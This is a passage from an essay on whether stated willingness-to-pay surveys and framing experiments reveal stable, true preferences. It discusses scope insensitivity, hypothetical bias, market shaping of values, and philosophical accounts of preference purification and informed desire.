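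Kahneman and Knetsch suggested that people were buying moral satisfaction, often called a warm glow, and could get about as much from a small good cause as from a large one. Later evidence counts against this as a general explanation. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments whose results generally did not fit it. Bishop (2018) notes that embedding also occurs with private goods and real transactions, where moral satisfaction is implausible. To test whether people were trying to please the interviewer, Carson and colleagues had half the respondents put their answers in a locked ballot box, and found no significant difference in WTP. But these findings don't refute the idea that people respond to a typical case and neglect quantity, since they could do so without enjoying giving.

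The form of payment may also affect whether people treat the question as an appeal for charity. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, an article in *Psychological Science*, reports that a psychological model of altruism explained what people would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. This gives survey designers a reason to ask about taxes instead of donations.

### The case for better surveys

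After the Exxon Valdez spill, NOAA convened a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to decide whether contingent valuation was good enough for damage claims. In 1993, the panel concluded that such surveys could give estimates, including of non-use value, "reliable enough to be the starting point" for a court or agency. Among other conditions, respondents had to receive adequate information about the programme, and their answers had to be adequately sensitive to scope.

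Carson argues that well-made surveys usually meet the condition on scope. His 1997 review covered studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good. In 31 of them, people would pay significantly more for the larger amount, and in four they would not. Two large government surveys that used in-person interviews and many pictures found very strong statistical evidence of an effect of scope.

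A weak statistical test can also hide an effect. Diamond and colleagues (1993) asked people about protecting wilderness areas of different sizes in the Rocky Mountain states and found no significant difference in WTP. Carson and Flores (1996) reanalysed the answers using the number of acres in each area and found a significant effect of size.

Clearer information can make people more responsive to quantity. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2000) asked people what they would pay to reduce a risk, giving some only a verbal description and others a visual aid as well. With only the verbal description, WTP was almost the same for small and large reductions. With one of the visual aids, it rose nearly in proportion to the reduction. This is strong evidence that some insensitivity to scope comes from misunderstanding the question rather than from lacking a value.

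Information can also change what people think they are buying. Gibson and Burton (2009), in *Choice Experiments*, summarise a study in which people would pay more for Louisiana wetlands after researchers reminded them of the wetlands' benefits. In another study they summarise, people would pay less for a Kentucky wetland after learning about substitutes. In several other studies, information made no significant difference. Hoehn (2000), in *Valuing Injury to Natural Resources*, found that people who read the same description had different ideas of how badly a place was damaged, and that they would pay more when they thought the damage was worse. A person may change her answer after learning more about a wetland and still hold the same basic values.

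Kahneman and colleagues accept that people can respond to quantity when a survey makes it noticeable and easy to judge, but argue that people still use it wrongly. In an experiment on endangered animals, a steeper population decline raised contributions by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species. If people valued each animal they saved, the increase should have been larger for the species they cared about more. People seemed to treat the size of the decline as a separate reason to give, regardless of the species.

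They also dispute one of the defenders' examples. Carson and colleagues (1994) found that people would pay more to repair damage from the pesticide DDT near Los Angeles when it affected two kinds of bird and two kinds of fish than when it affected only the fish. The birds were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, and the fish were fairly obscure, so people who cared only about the most appealing animal on the list would have given the same pattern of answers.

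### How much sensitivity is enough

A survey can pass a scope test even if people would pay only slightly more for a much larger amount, because with enough respondents an increase of 1% would be statistically significant. The table shows results from four studies that Kahneman and colleagues cite. The last column shows the percentage by which WTP would rise with each doubling of the quantity, if that percentage were constant.

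| Good | Increase in quantity | Increase in WTP | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 times | 1.1 times | 1% |
| Wilderness areas protected | 57 times | 1.3 times | 4% |
| Drinking-water risk removed | 600 times | 4 times | 16% |
| Road injuries prevented | 3 times | 1.3 times | 17% |

For many goods, theory does not require WTP to double when the quantity doubles. Someone may care a lot about keeping a few wild places and much less about the fiftieth. Carson and colleagues think this is common with environmental goods, and that an analyst is more likely to go wrong by rejecting results in which WTP changes little with quantity than by accepting them. But for small reductions in the risk of death, twice the reduction should be worth about twice as much, because paying to halve an already tiny risk barely changes a person's desire for more safety or how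 much money she has.

Peter Diamond proposed a stricter standard called the add-up test. Apart from a small adjustment for income, what people would pay for two goods together should equal what they would pay for the first plus what they would pay for the second if they already had the first. The air quality example passes, because $130 equals $100 plus $30. People can value each addition less than the one before, as long as the amounts add up. Kahneman and colleagues predict that surveys will not reliably pass this test, whatever their design.

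How much WTP rises with the amount of a good can decide which project an agency chooses. Suppose 100,000 households would pay an average of $60 to protect 2,000 acres of wetland. Protecting another 2,000 acres is worth $240,000 to them if doubling the area raises WTP by 4%, and $6 million if it doubles WTP. A survey could pass a scope test in either case.

### Promises that cost nothing

People may also overstate what they would pay (hypothetical bias). *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that compared hypothetical WTP with WTP when people really had to pay. Hypothetical amounts were 21% higher on average, and the gap was larger for more expensive products. Asking people directly for an amount gave more accurate results than inferring it from their choices between products, contrary to what many researchers had assumed.

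These studies covered only private goods, so the 21% may not apply to a wetland. Boyle mentions three early experiments with Wisconsin deer hunting permits, where hypothetical answers were too high by 25%, 33% and 0%. Hunters know what a permit is for and have often paid for similar trips. Few people have paid separately to protect a wetland they don't visit, so researchers have little real spending to compare with their answers.

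Overstating a value is different from constructing it. Suppose a woman would pay $50 for the wetland however the question was worded, but always says $60 because she won't have to pay what she says. Her value is stable, and an analyst who knew the size of the exaggeration could correct for it. Now suppose she says she would pay $20 after one wording and $50 after another, and pays that amount each time. She shows no hypothetical bias, but neither payment reveals a value that she held regardless of the wording. Social security numbers affected students' bids even though the bids could lead to a real purchase.

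### What official guidance accepts

Kahneman and colleagues would still let public attitudes influence policy, but without asking people for dollar amounts. They propose that experts and officials agree on dollar values for a set of imaginary cases of environmental damage, ranging from mild to severe. The experts and officials would have to defend these values. After a real spill, members of the public would rate its importance relative to those cases, and its place among them would determine the damages.

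The US agency NOAA's 1996 guidelines for oil spills recommended basing damages on the cost of restoration, including the cost of making up for what the public loses until the area recovers. This largely avoids asking people what the birds or marshes are worth in dollars. But an agency cannot use restoration costs to judge whether a new rule is worth its cost, and the US Environmental Protection Agency still accepts stated-preference surveys for that purpose in its 2024 guidelines.

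## Stability over time, experience and learning

An agency that spends $4 million based on a survey would want to know whether the same survey would give much the same result two months later. Stability might mean that the average answer stays the same, that each person's answer stays the same, or that answers settle as people get practice. People easily confuse these findings. If each person's answer stays the same, the average must too, but the average can also stay the same while individual answers change. Answers that settle with practice may have changed a lot first.

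Suppose four people say what they would pay to protect the wetland, once in March and once in May:

| | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | $20 | $80 |
| Ben | $40 | $20 |
| Cara | $80 | $100 |
| Dan | $100 | $40 |
| Average | $60 | $60 |

The average is $60 both times, but the correlation between the March and May answers is zero. We would expect something like this if people made up their answers from the wording of the survey, because the same wording would produce about the same spread of answers each time, with different people giving the high and low ones. A steady average is therefore weak evidence that anyone in the group has a steady value. A high correlation does not guarantee steady answers either. If all four people had answered $20 higher in May than in March, the correlation would have been perfect, but the average would have risen by a third.

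Someone who says in five successive interviews that she would pay $20, $90, $50, $62 and $60 has settled near $60, although her first two answers looked inconsistent. Her answers alone don't show whether $60 was her value all along.

### A North Sea survey repeated after two weeks

Brouwer (2012), in *Constructed preference stability*, asked Dutch households what they would pay for marine reserves in the North Sea. He posted a questionnaire to 7,000 households in October 2006, and 17% replied. It asked whether the household would pay a stated amount, between €5 and €250, in income tax every year for ten years. One group then named the most they would pay. The other group answered a second yes-or-no question, at a different amount, before naming their maximum. Two weeks later, interviewers telephoned people who had given their phone numbers and repeated the questions.

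The table shows average WTP per household per year, estimated from the yes-or-no answers.

| Group and answers used | People | First survey | Two weeks later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 89 | €186.50 | €162.90 | −12.7% |
| Two questions, first answer only | 181 | €142.00 | €137.40 | −3.2% |
| Two questions, both answers | 177 | €109.20 | €107.50 | −1.6% |

None of the changes was statistically significant. Brouwer concludes that the values stayed largely stable, and that practice in answering a second question made them more stable. The evidence about practice is weaker than the percentages suggest. In the group with one question, the average would have needed to change by roughly €80 to be statistically significant. The two groups' averages also differed by €44.50 in the first survey, even though both groups had answered the same opening question. That difference is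 larger than the change in either group's average over the two weeks.

Memory may account for some of the stability. In the group asked two questions, 45% recalled the exact maximum they had named, and people who remember an answer may repeat it to seem consistent.

Forty-three percent of respondents could not say whether the state of the North Sea had improved or worsened over the past decade, and just over 30% were unfamiliar with the information in the questionnaire. The less familiar people were with it, the more they said the survey had influenced the value they put on protecting the sea, though the correlation was weak (−0.22). Based on first answers alone, people who reported some influence would pay €92.50 on average and those who reported none would pay €65.30. With the second answers included, the averages were €97.90 and €92.30. Brouwer takes this as a sign that practice filters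 out the survey's influence. But the gap closed mainly because the average rose by €27 among people who reported no influence, whereas a fading influence would be expected to change the answers of people who reported one. The original gap could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

A follow-up question can make answers steadier for a less welcome reason. Brouwer writes a person's value at the second question as

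WTP₂ = (1 − γ)WTP₁ + γ*B* + δ,

where *B* is the first price she heard, γ measures how strongly that price pulls her answer, and δ is any general shift, for example because a second price gives her a reason to answer strategically. Suppose γ is 0.3, δ is zero and the first price is €100. Someone who started at €60 moves to €72, and someone who started at €140 moves to €128. Their answers are now closer together, and a second survey with the same prices would pull them the same way again. Some pull of this kind seems likely here, because the opening price strongly predicted the maximum that people named.

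Brouwer compares averages, so his results don't show whether the same households gave the same answers. In the surveys by Chapman and colleagues, individuals' answers about lottery tickets were fairly consistent, and still partly consistent after six months. But a lottery ticket pays money and needs little explanation, so we should expect answers about a marine reserve to be less consistent.

### Finding a value or picking up a price

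In 1996, Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people may start with a poor idea of what they want but, with incentives, repetition and feedback, find the preferences they had all along. If so, survey researchers should trust later answers more than early ones. Brouwer cites Bateman and colleagues (2008), who drew this conclusion from a series of questions about different goods. This conflicts with official advice to ask a single yes-or-no question.

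Markets can supply the feedback, but only when people's errors lead them into a bad trade or make them miss a good one. Suppose a jar of honey is worth $6 to a woman who bids $9 for it in a sealed auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the next bid is $8, she pays $8 for something worth $6 to her, and after a few such purchases she should bid less. If the next bid is $5, her mistake costs her nothing, and she doesn't learn from it.

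Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, set out a rival explanation, the shaping hypothesis. On this view, people's preferences adjust in response to the prices they see, so bids can settle without anyone discovering a pre-existing value.

Suppose a woman first bids $4 for the honey and then closes half of the remaining distance to a target in every round. The target is her true value of $6 under the discovery hypothesis and the market price under the shaping hypothesis, as in Brouwer's equation with γ equal to one half.

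| Round | Discovery, at any price | Shaping, price of $3 | Shaping, price of $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 2 | $5.00 | $3.50 | $6.50 |
| 3 | $5.50 | $3.25 | $7.75 |
| 4 | $5.75 | $3.13 | $8.38 |

Her bids settle in every column, so an experimenter who ran one market and watched the changes get smaller could not tell which column she was in. To find out, the experimenter would have to give groups of similar people different prices for the same good. The groups should end up bidding about the same if people are discovering their values, but keep bidding differently if prices are shaping those values.

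Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, ran an experiment in markets designed to give people a reason to bid their true values. They manipulated the prices people expected, and also let different markets generate different prices. Both kinds of price cue systematically affected what people bid and what the good sold for. These effects persisted to varying degrees even after people had more experience of the market. An earlier version of the paper reported "strong support" for the hypothesis that markets shape preferences.

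This is good evidence that market experience does not simply uncover existing values, but it does not show that people's values are only remembered prices, since some of the effects may have faded with experience. A market price can also signal quality, so a bidder who sees strangers pay $9 for unfamiliar honey may raise her bid even though her tastes have not changed.

### Why vanishing reversals fit both hypotheses

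Preference reversals have disappeared in some repeated experimental markets. Defenders of standard theory have taken this as support for discovery, but shaping can produce the same result. Suppose three people bid for two bets, and the middle bid sets each price. They bid $3, $4 and $11 for the long shot, and all bid $5 for the safer bet. The person who bid $11 shows a reversal because she picks the safer bet when choosing between the two. After several rounds she bids less than $5 for the long shot, and the reversal is gone. She may have learned from experience that she valued the long shot less than the safer bet, or her bids may have drifted towards the $4 price she kept seeing.

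Shaping could also preserve reversals. If most of the group had overpriced the long shot, its market price would have been high, and people who moved their bids towards that price would have kept overpricing it. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones*, ran two experiments on reversals in repeated auctions and investigated, among other mechanisms, this tendency to adjust bids towards earlier prices.

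The gap between buying and selling prices can be read in the same two ways. A buyer who starts at $4 and a seller who starts at $9 will both end up near $6 if they keep seeing a price of $6, whether or not the good was worth $6 to either of them.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010), in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, studied preference reversals and the gap between buying and selling prices in repeated markets, with controls that earlier studies had neglected. The gap shrank with repetition, but reversals did not decline. They conclude that this casts doubt on the idea that repeated markets generally reveal consistent preferences, even among the traders whose bids determine the price. A supporter of the discovered preference hypothesis could reply that people needed more rounds or clearer feedback. But if every remaining reversal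 is attributed to lack of practice, no experiment could count against the hypothesis.

### Practice with noises and microwave ovens

*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) studied how people form preferences about something new, using unpleasant noises. The noises differed in loudness, length and the number of points listeners earned towards their pay. The 84 students were split into four groups for 20 opening rounds. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and a second also heard them. A third chose between two noises when one was plainly the better deal, and a fourth made hard choices that involved trade-offs. All the students then made 45 choices between pairs of new noises, hearing each one they chose, and divided 100 points among the noises to show which they preferred.

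Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice contradicted these final ratings. Among students who had started by hearing noises without choosing, this happened in 35% of the first nine choices and 21% of the last nine. Contradictions became significantly less frequent over the 45 choices in three of the groups, but not in the group that had started with hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely think this is because that group's preferences had already settled. The total number of contradictions did not differ significantly in any planned comparison between groups. Students who had started with easy choices were the most confident about their preferences, and those who had started with hard choices were the least.

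In another study, 39 students made 12 choices from sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all six ovens in the study. Their choices contradicted their ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. They also chose faster and became more certain about how much weight to give price, capacity and power. Their consistency improved, but only modestly, since choosing at random would contradict the ratings about 67% of the time.

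Using the final ratings as the standard can also make drifting tastes look as if they have settled. If a student's tastes keep drifting a little with every choice, her last choices will still agree with the ratings better than her first ones do, because she made them just before the ratings. Her growing certainty would not rule out such drift, because in the noise study the most confident students were not the most consistent.

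Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish a preference becoming stable from acquiring a taste. Many people start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones. After ten years such a drinker may have firm preferences, but it would be strange to say that she already preferred bitter beer at her first sip without knowing it.

A lasting preference can even begin with an arbitrary arrangement of the options. *Constructing Stable Preferences* leaves this possibility open, and *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* reports two experiments that support it. A decoy option affected how much weight people learned to give each attribute, and the effect carried over to a later set of choices. Their later choices followed from an arbitrary start, as did those of the students who priced wine after seeing a random number.

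### Simonson's inherent preferences

The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that psychologists had exaggerated how much people construct their preferences. According to *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008), he thinks experimenters tend to design tasks that make construction likely, and that many of the effects they find arise because people have trouble judging a single option by itself. He proposes that people also have inherent preferences, which last for long periods and may lie dormant until the person encounters the right object. His examples include his own immediate liking for a pillow and people's enthusiasm for the Nintendo Wii's motion-sensitive controller, which they could not have asked for before it existed.

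Kivetz and colleagues broadly agree, but prefer to speak of dispositions. A child who has never eaten chocolate may have a disposition to like sweet things, and so prefer chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both. She forms the preference on the spot, but a stable disposition determines it. Kivetz and colleagues also argue that some of the best-known evidence that preferences are constructed depends on such dispositions, since a decoy can make an apartment look better only if people already prefer, say, a shorter commute to a longer one.

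They describe a formula from Tversky and Simonson (1993) that allows for both influences:

*V*(*x*, *S*) = *v*(*x*) + θ*g*(*x*, *S*).

Here *V* is the value a person shows for option *x* in context *S*, *v* is the part that does not depend on context, *g* is the part that does, and θ is the weight on that second part. Suppose a woman says in two surveys that she would pay $60 for the wetland. The $60 could be $55 from *v* and $5 from the context, or $20 from *v* and $40 from the context. If both surveys use the same wording and opening price, *S* is the same and so is her answer. Repeating the question in the same context therefore cannot separate the two parts, however long the researchers wait between surveys.

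*The Elasticity of Preferences* describes two studies that come closer to separating stable preferences from constructed ones. While people were choosing between options with several attributes, their preferences for the attributes shifted to support the option they were about to pick. Six to eight weeks later, those preferences had returned to near their original levels. When people chose again, their preferences shifted to support the second choice, whichever option they picked. So people had fairly stable baseline preferences that changed temporarily as they made each choice. The studies measured preferences for attributes, though, and people may have no comparable baseline for dollar values.

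Defenders of construction replied to Simonson in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They argue that stable preferences are compatible with construction, that earlier research had already dealt with stability, and that the meaning of "inherent" is unclear. They would rather study the conditions that make preferences stable. They add that construction can affect how much people enjoy something as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. This weakens the suggestion that experience brings out a person's real preference, because the experience may also depend on context.

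Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is currently hard to test whether an inherent preference caused a particular choice. Simonson may have had a dormant liking for that kind of pillow, or something in the shop may have made it appealing. The idea of inherent preferences is more useful for broad dispositions, such as a liking for sweetness or comfort, because researchers can check whether these predict choices across many products and settings. A person's disposition to care about nature may well exist before any survey about a wetland, but it does not determine whether they value the wetland at $20 or $60 a year.

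### Goods that people know well enough

Stable answers after an interview, an auction or years of shopping do not show that the preference was there beforehand. People may settle on a figure because they discovered a preference they already had, because the experience shaped one, because they acquired a taste, or because they remember their earlier answer. Whether the preference's origin matters depends on what one wants to know. Someone who has bought a $3 coffee every morning for ten years values it before any interviewer asks. The café's prices may have helped to form that value, but she would still lose something she cares about if the café closed.

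Things people buy often, such as everyday food and regular bus journeys, are the clearest cases of preferences learned through experience. People soon find out whether they enjoyed the purchase, and can easily choose differently next time. They also see different prices and alternatives over the years, so their preferences have lasted through some changes of context. Hunting permits and holidays are in between, because people buy them less often and each trip is different.

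People choose a house or a surgical treatment only a few times, and usually never learn how the alternative would have turned out. Most people have even less chance to learn what a wetland is worth to them. An angler can find out how much she enjoys fishing there, but a household that pays $60 and never visits will have no experience to show whether $60 was too much. An agency would learn more about how firmly such households hold their values by changing the wording and opening price in a second survey than by repeating the first exactly.

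## Whether a true value lies behind the answers

A second survey with different wording can show that people's answers depend on the wording, but not which answer is right, or whether either is. The problem is easier to see with one person and higher stakes. Suppose a woman with lung cancer can have surgery or radiotherapy, and her doctor has these made-up figures:

| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
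|---|---|---|
| Survive the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Are alive after five years | 35 | 20 |
| Die during the treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Die within five years | 65 | 80 |

She chooses surgery if the doctor reads out the first two rows, but radiotherapy if the doctor reads out the last two. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues found that fewer people chose surgery over radiotherapy when they read about deaths than when they read about survivors.

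### Two questions about value

A true preference is one that would remain without errors and irrelevant influences. Whether the woman has one is a separate question from whether surgery is better for her, whatever she prefers. A man may firmly prefer to keep smoking even though it is bad for him, and the woman may have no preference even though one of the treatments would give her a better life.

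Experiments on wording bear on the first question because they compare people's answers with one another. They don't compare answers with the value of the thing itself, which nobody has measured independently. When museum visitors estimated the height of California's tallest redwood, their answers shifted towards the number in the question, but the tree still had a height. Similarly, unstable answers about a wetland don't show that it has no value.

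The comparison with the redwood is limited because a surveyor can measure the tree, whereas someone who thinks a wetland is valuable whatever people prefer has to argue for that view. If the argument relies on intuitions that change with the wording, the experiments are a reason to trust it less.

The two questions are the same if what is good for a person is simply getting what she prefers. On that view, if the woman has no preference between the treatments, neither is better for her. Thoma (2026) writes in *The precision fallacy* that most economists use a notion of welfare that defers to people's own attitudes or choices, so that officials don't impose their own idea of what is good for people. The philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that well-being consists of getting what one prefers. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence of what benefits people, because people usually choose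 with their own benefit in mind.

### The argument from inconsistent answers

The argument that the woman had no preference before the doctor spoke has three premises:

1. If she had a stable preference between the treatments, she would give the same answer to equivalent questions.
2. The survival figures and the death figures pose equivalent questions.
3. Her answers differ.

It follows that she had no stable preference between the treatments.

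The first premise treats having a preference as the same as expressing it. The woman might prefer surgery and still turn it down because the word "die" frightens her. O'Donoghue and colleagues showed that ordinary mistakes could produce many of the known reversals between bets without any change of preference. Adding "unless she makes a mistake" repairs the premise, but then the argument needs a way to recognise mistakes.

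Sometimes a mistake is easy to identify. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of companies that sell the same energy at different tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and since everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, it is reasonable to call this a mistake. The woman has no such standard, because the figures don't determine how she should weigh a one-in-ten chance of dying in hospital against a better chance of being alive in five years.

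The second premise can fail because, as McKenzie, Sher and colleagues argue, a frame often carries information. If the woman takes the doctor's talk of deaths as a warning, she has received different information and may reasonably give a different answer.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing in *Frame It Again* (2020) that it can be rational to value the same thing differently under two descriptions, even when you know it is the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather obey the goddess Artemis than fail his ships and people, and would rather fail them than murder his daughter, though he knows that obeying Artemis means killing her. Each description highlights a real reason. Similarly, the woman could accurately think of surgery as a better chance of seeing her son grow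 up or as a one-in-ten chance of never waking up.

Infante and colleagues, drawing on the economist Michael Bacharach, argue that whether someone has broken a rule of consistency depends on which options the theorist counts as the same, and that decision theory does not settle this. But if theorists could count any two descriptions as different options, they would never find anyone inconsistent. It seems better to show the woman the whole table and ask her whether "90 survive" and "10 die" are the same fact and whether her answers should have matched. If she says yes to both, the questions were equivalent by her own standard. Hill (2008) argues in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)* that constructing preferences is generally rational, but accepts that it is fair to call someone irrational for favouring a treatment that cures 80% of people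 over one that fails to cure 20%.

The third premise is true of the woman, but only for one pair of treatments. She would refuse an operation that killed 90 patients out of 100 however the doctor described it. Her answers show at most that she has no stable preference between these two treatments at these rates. Similarly, people's rankings can stay the same while the amounts they would pay vary. Students' prices for wine depended on a random number, but nearly all the students valued the rare bottle above the average one.

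So the argument works only for a person who makes no mistake, regards the two questions as equivalent, and still answers them differently. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a mistake.

### A latent preference behind a bias

Many behavioural economists would say that the woman has a single underlying preference and that one of the descriptions distorts it. Infante and colleagues call this a latent preference and, following Hausman, call the attempt to work it out preference purification. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", want to make people better off by their own judgement, which they define as what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control.

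The view is attractive because people make mistakes they would want corrected. If the woman misheard "10 die" as "10 survive", her refusal would not show what she wanted. The view also lets a doctor correct her without claiming to know better than she does what matters in life.

In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a method of purification for a similar problem, in which a physician has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The method fits prospect theory to those answers. In this model, people give some probabilities too much or too little weight and count losses more heavily than gains. The method then removes both distortions and calculates which treatment is best under the corrected model.

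As a simplified example, suppose the woman cares equally about each percentage point on her chance of surviving the treatment and each point on her chance of being alive after five years. Surgery lowers the first chance by 10 points and raises the second by 15, so it is better by 5 points. Suppose also that when she hears the death figures, she treats the 10% chance of dying during surgery as if it were 20%. Surgery then seems worse by 5 points. The method changes the 20% back to 10% and recommends surgery.

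Infante and colleagues doubt that there is an error to remove. They point out that people in experiments on risk usually know the probabilities, because the experimenter has told them. The woman acts as though she believed that 20 out of 100 patients die during surgery, but if asked, she would say 10. She may be giving extra weight to an early death because it would leave her no time to say goodbye.

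Their broader objection is that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser whose decisions are distorted by faulty psychology. Economists who assume such an agent use psychology to explain departures from rational choice, but don't explain how the agent forms consistent preferences. There is no obvious reason to expect what psychologists call System 2, the slow, reflective thinking that some might identify with this agent, to produce a complete set of preferences by itself. It probably evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1, to help with problems that System 1 could not handle.

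To test the assumption, they imagine a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control, and knows every published fact. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is more valuable to him. If they don't, he may still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choice could then still depend on the layout of the counter, even though he has none of Joe's limitations.

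The example applies only partly to the woman. With SuperReasoner's abilities, she would convert death figures into survival figures at once, so she would know the whole table even if the doctor showed her only half. But she might still find nothing that settled how much a death next week matters compared with a death in four years.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without an inner agent. Beck appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. On such a view, an analyst could say that the woman ought to have consistent preferences without claiming that she already has them. Thoma agrees that people ought to be consistent but argues that purification can still fail. The woman could become consistent by choosing surgery under both descriptions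 or radiotherapy under both, and consistency alone doesn't favour either.

### Mistakes of fact and logic

The economist Douglas Bernheim offers a narrower defence. He and Antonio Rangel would set aside a choice only when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options or their consequences. Sugden discusses one of Bernheim's examples in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. A yellow box holds pears and a red box holds apples. Norma knows this but misremembers, and takes the yellow box because she expects bananas. If she had looked inside, she would have taken the red box. Sugden accepts that the red box is better for her.

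A harder case comes from an experiment in which Bernheim took part. People valued the same investment twice, once from its final payout and once from its rate of return. When someone who didn't understand compound interest gave two different values, the researchers treated the one based on the payout as correct. Sugden objects that the payout and the rate are like two languages for describing the same investment, and that neither is more correct. Failing to translate between them doesn't prove that a person made a mistake in one of them.

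This seems too strict for some investors. An investor who saw the payout and said, "I had no idea it would come to that much", would have shown that they misjudged what the rate of return meant. But the comparison with languages fits the woman well, since survival figures and death figures also describe the same facts in two ways. If she can translate between them and still feels differently about them, she has made no mistake of fact or logic. Bernheim's method would then keep both answers and leave open which treatment is better for her.

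Infante and colleagues accept a more modest use of purification, which they call regularisation. For example, a model of unemployment may give each person one home address, although some people have two and others have none. The single address is a simplification and isn't meant to show where each person really lives. A physician who has to act could likewise adjust a patient's inconsistent answers to make them consistent, and Bleichrodt and colleagues sometimes defend their own method in similarly practical terms. Adjusting the answers gives the physician a way to decide, but it doesn't justify saying that the patient really wanted the treatment.

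### What a fully informed patient would want

Some philosophers take a person's true preference to be what she would want if she knew more. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton (1986) proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. His test concerns the actual self because the two versions may need different things. For example, the informed version might well want her actual self to get a second opinion, even though she would not need one herself.

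This approach explains how people can be wrong about what is good for them without making anyone else the judge. It also fits medical practice, since doctors don't treat a patient's consent as valid if it rests on false information. It doesn't assume that a perfectly rational agent already exists inside the patient, because it concerns what she would want under conditions that may never occur.

However, the woman's answer may still depend on how she receives the facts. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman objects that people can represent the same facts in different ways, in words or pictures for example, and that these can produce different desires. Vivid accounts of 90 people going home from hospital and of 10 funerals are both accurate. The woman could hear both, but their order might matter. Sellers put a lower price on a mug when they listed its drawbacks first,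 and she too might decide differently if she thought about the funerals first.

David Sobel (1994) raises a difficulty about comparing whole lives. Knowing what a life is like may require living it, and some lives depend on ignorance. A person who grows up in a closed religious community and never hears of any other way to live has experiences that a fully informed person can't have. Someone comparing lives could perhaps live each in turn and forget the others, but she would then have to compare them from memory, and it is unclear why that comparison should be right.

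Connie Rosati (1995) asks why anyone should care what her fully informed self would want. Taking in all that experience might change her personality so much that she would have little in common with the person she was supposed to advise. Thoma, who mentions this debate, thinks economists have a somewhat easier task if they only try to correct people's choice of means to their existing ends.

These objections matter less when the choice depends on a few facts, such as which tariff is cheapest. They apply in part to the woman's choice, because she can learn a lot from people who had each treatment, but nobody can tell her what it is like to die during the operation. Full information must also exclude the outcome of her own treatment. If her informed self knew that she would survive surgery and live for another ten years, it could easily recommend surgery, but that recommendation would be no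 guide to which risks the actual woman should take.

### Preference as an overall judgement

Hausman defines a preference as a "total subjective comparative evaluation", a definition that Infante and colleagues discuss at length. In this sense, a person prefers one option to another if she ranks it higher after considering everything she thinks affects how much she values them. Such a preference is closer to a judgement than to a feeling, so she can give reasons for it and others can argue with her.

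By this definition, the woman's first answer may not have expressed a preference, because she had heard only half of the table and said what she felt. Once she has considered the whole table, and if she agrees that it makes no difference whether people count the survivors or the dead, she can't coherently judge surgery better under the first count and worse under the second. Hausman can therefore explain why preferences should not depend on the description, while other accounts often take this for granted.

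A famous example suggests how such reflection might go. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices between lotteries, devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In each choice, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize:

| Ticket | First choice, safer | First choice, riskier | Second choice, safer | Second choice, riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
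| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Savage at first preferred the safer lottery in the first choice, where it pays $500,000 for certain, and the riskier one in the second. Many people do the same. He then noticed that in each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both lotteries, and that the other eleven tickets offer the same prizes in both choices. He asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He decided he would not, switched to the safer lottery in the second choice, and felt that he had corrected an error.

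Infante and colleagues don't fault Savage's revision, but doubt that it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Someone else could go through the same table, feel more confident about the riskier lottery in the second choice, and change the first choice instead. That person would end up as consistent as Savage. Savage's feeling that he had corrected an error doesn't show that he had the final preference from the start.

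The woman's doctor faces a practical version of this problem. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about informed consent. Under shared decision-making, the doctor supplies information and the patient decides, which is supposed to keep the doctor from imposing their wishes on her. But if the doctor's explanation helps form her preference, the doctor can't claim to be merely informing her. MacLean concludes that doctors should help patients form preferences consciously and without dominating them, through a longer conversation than usual. Slovic suggests that working out a strong rationale might also protect a patient from regret.

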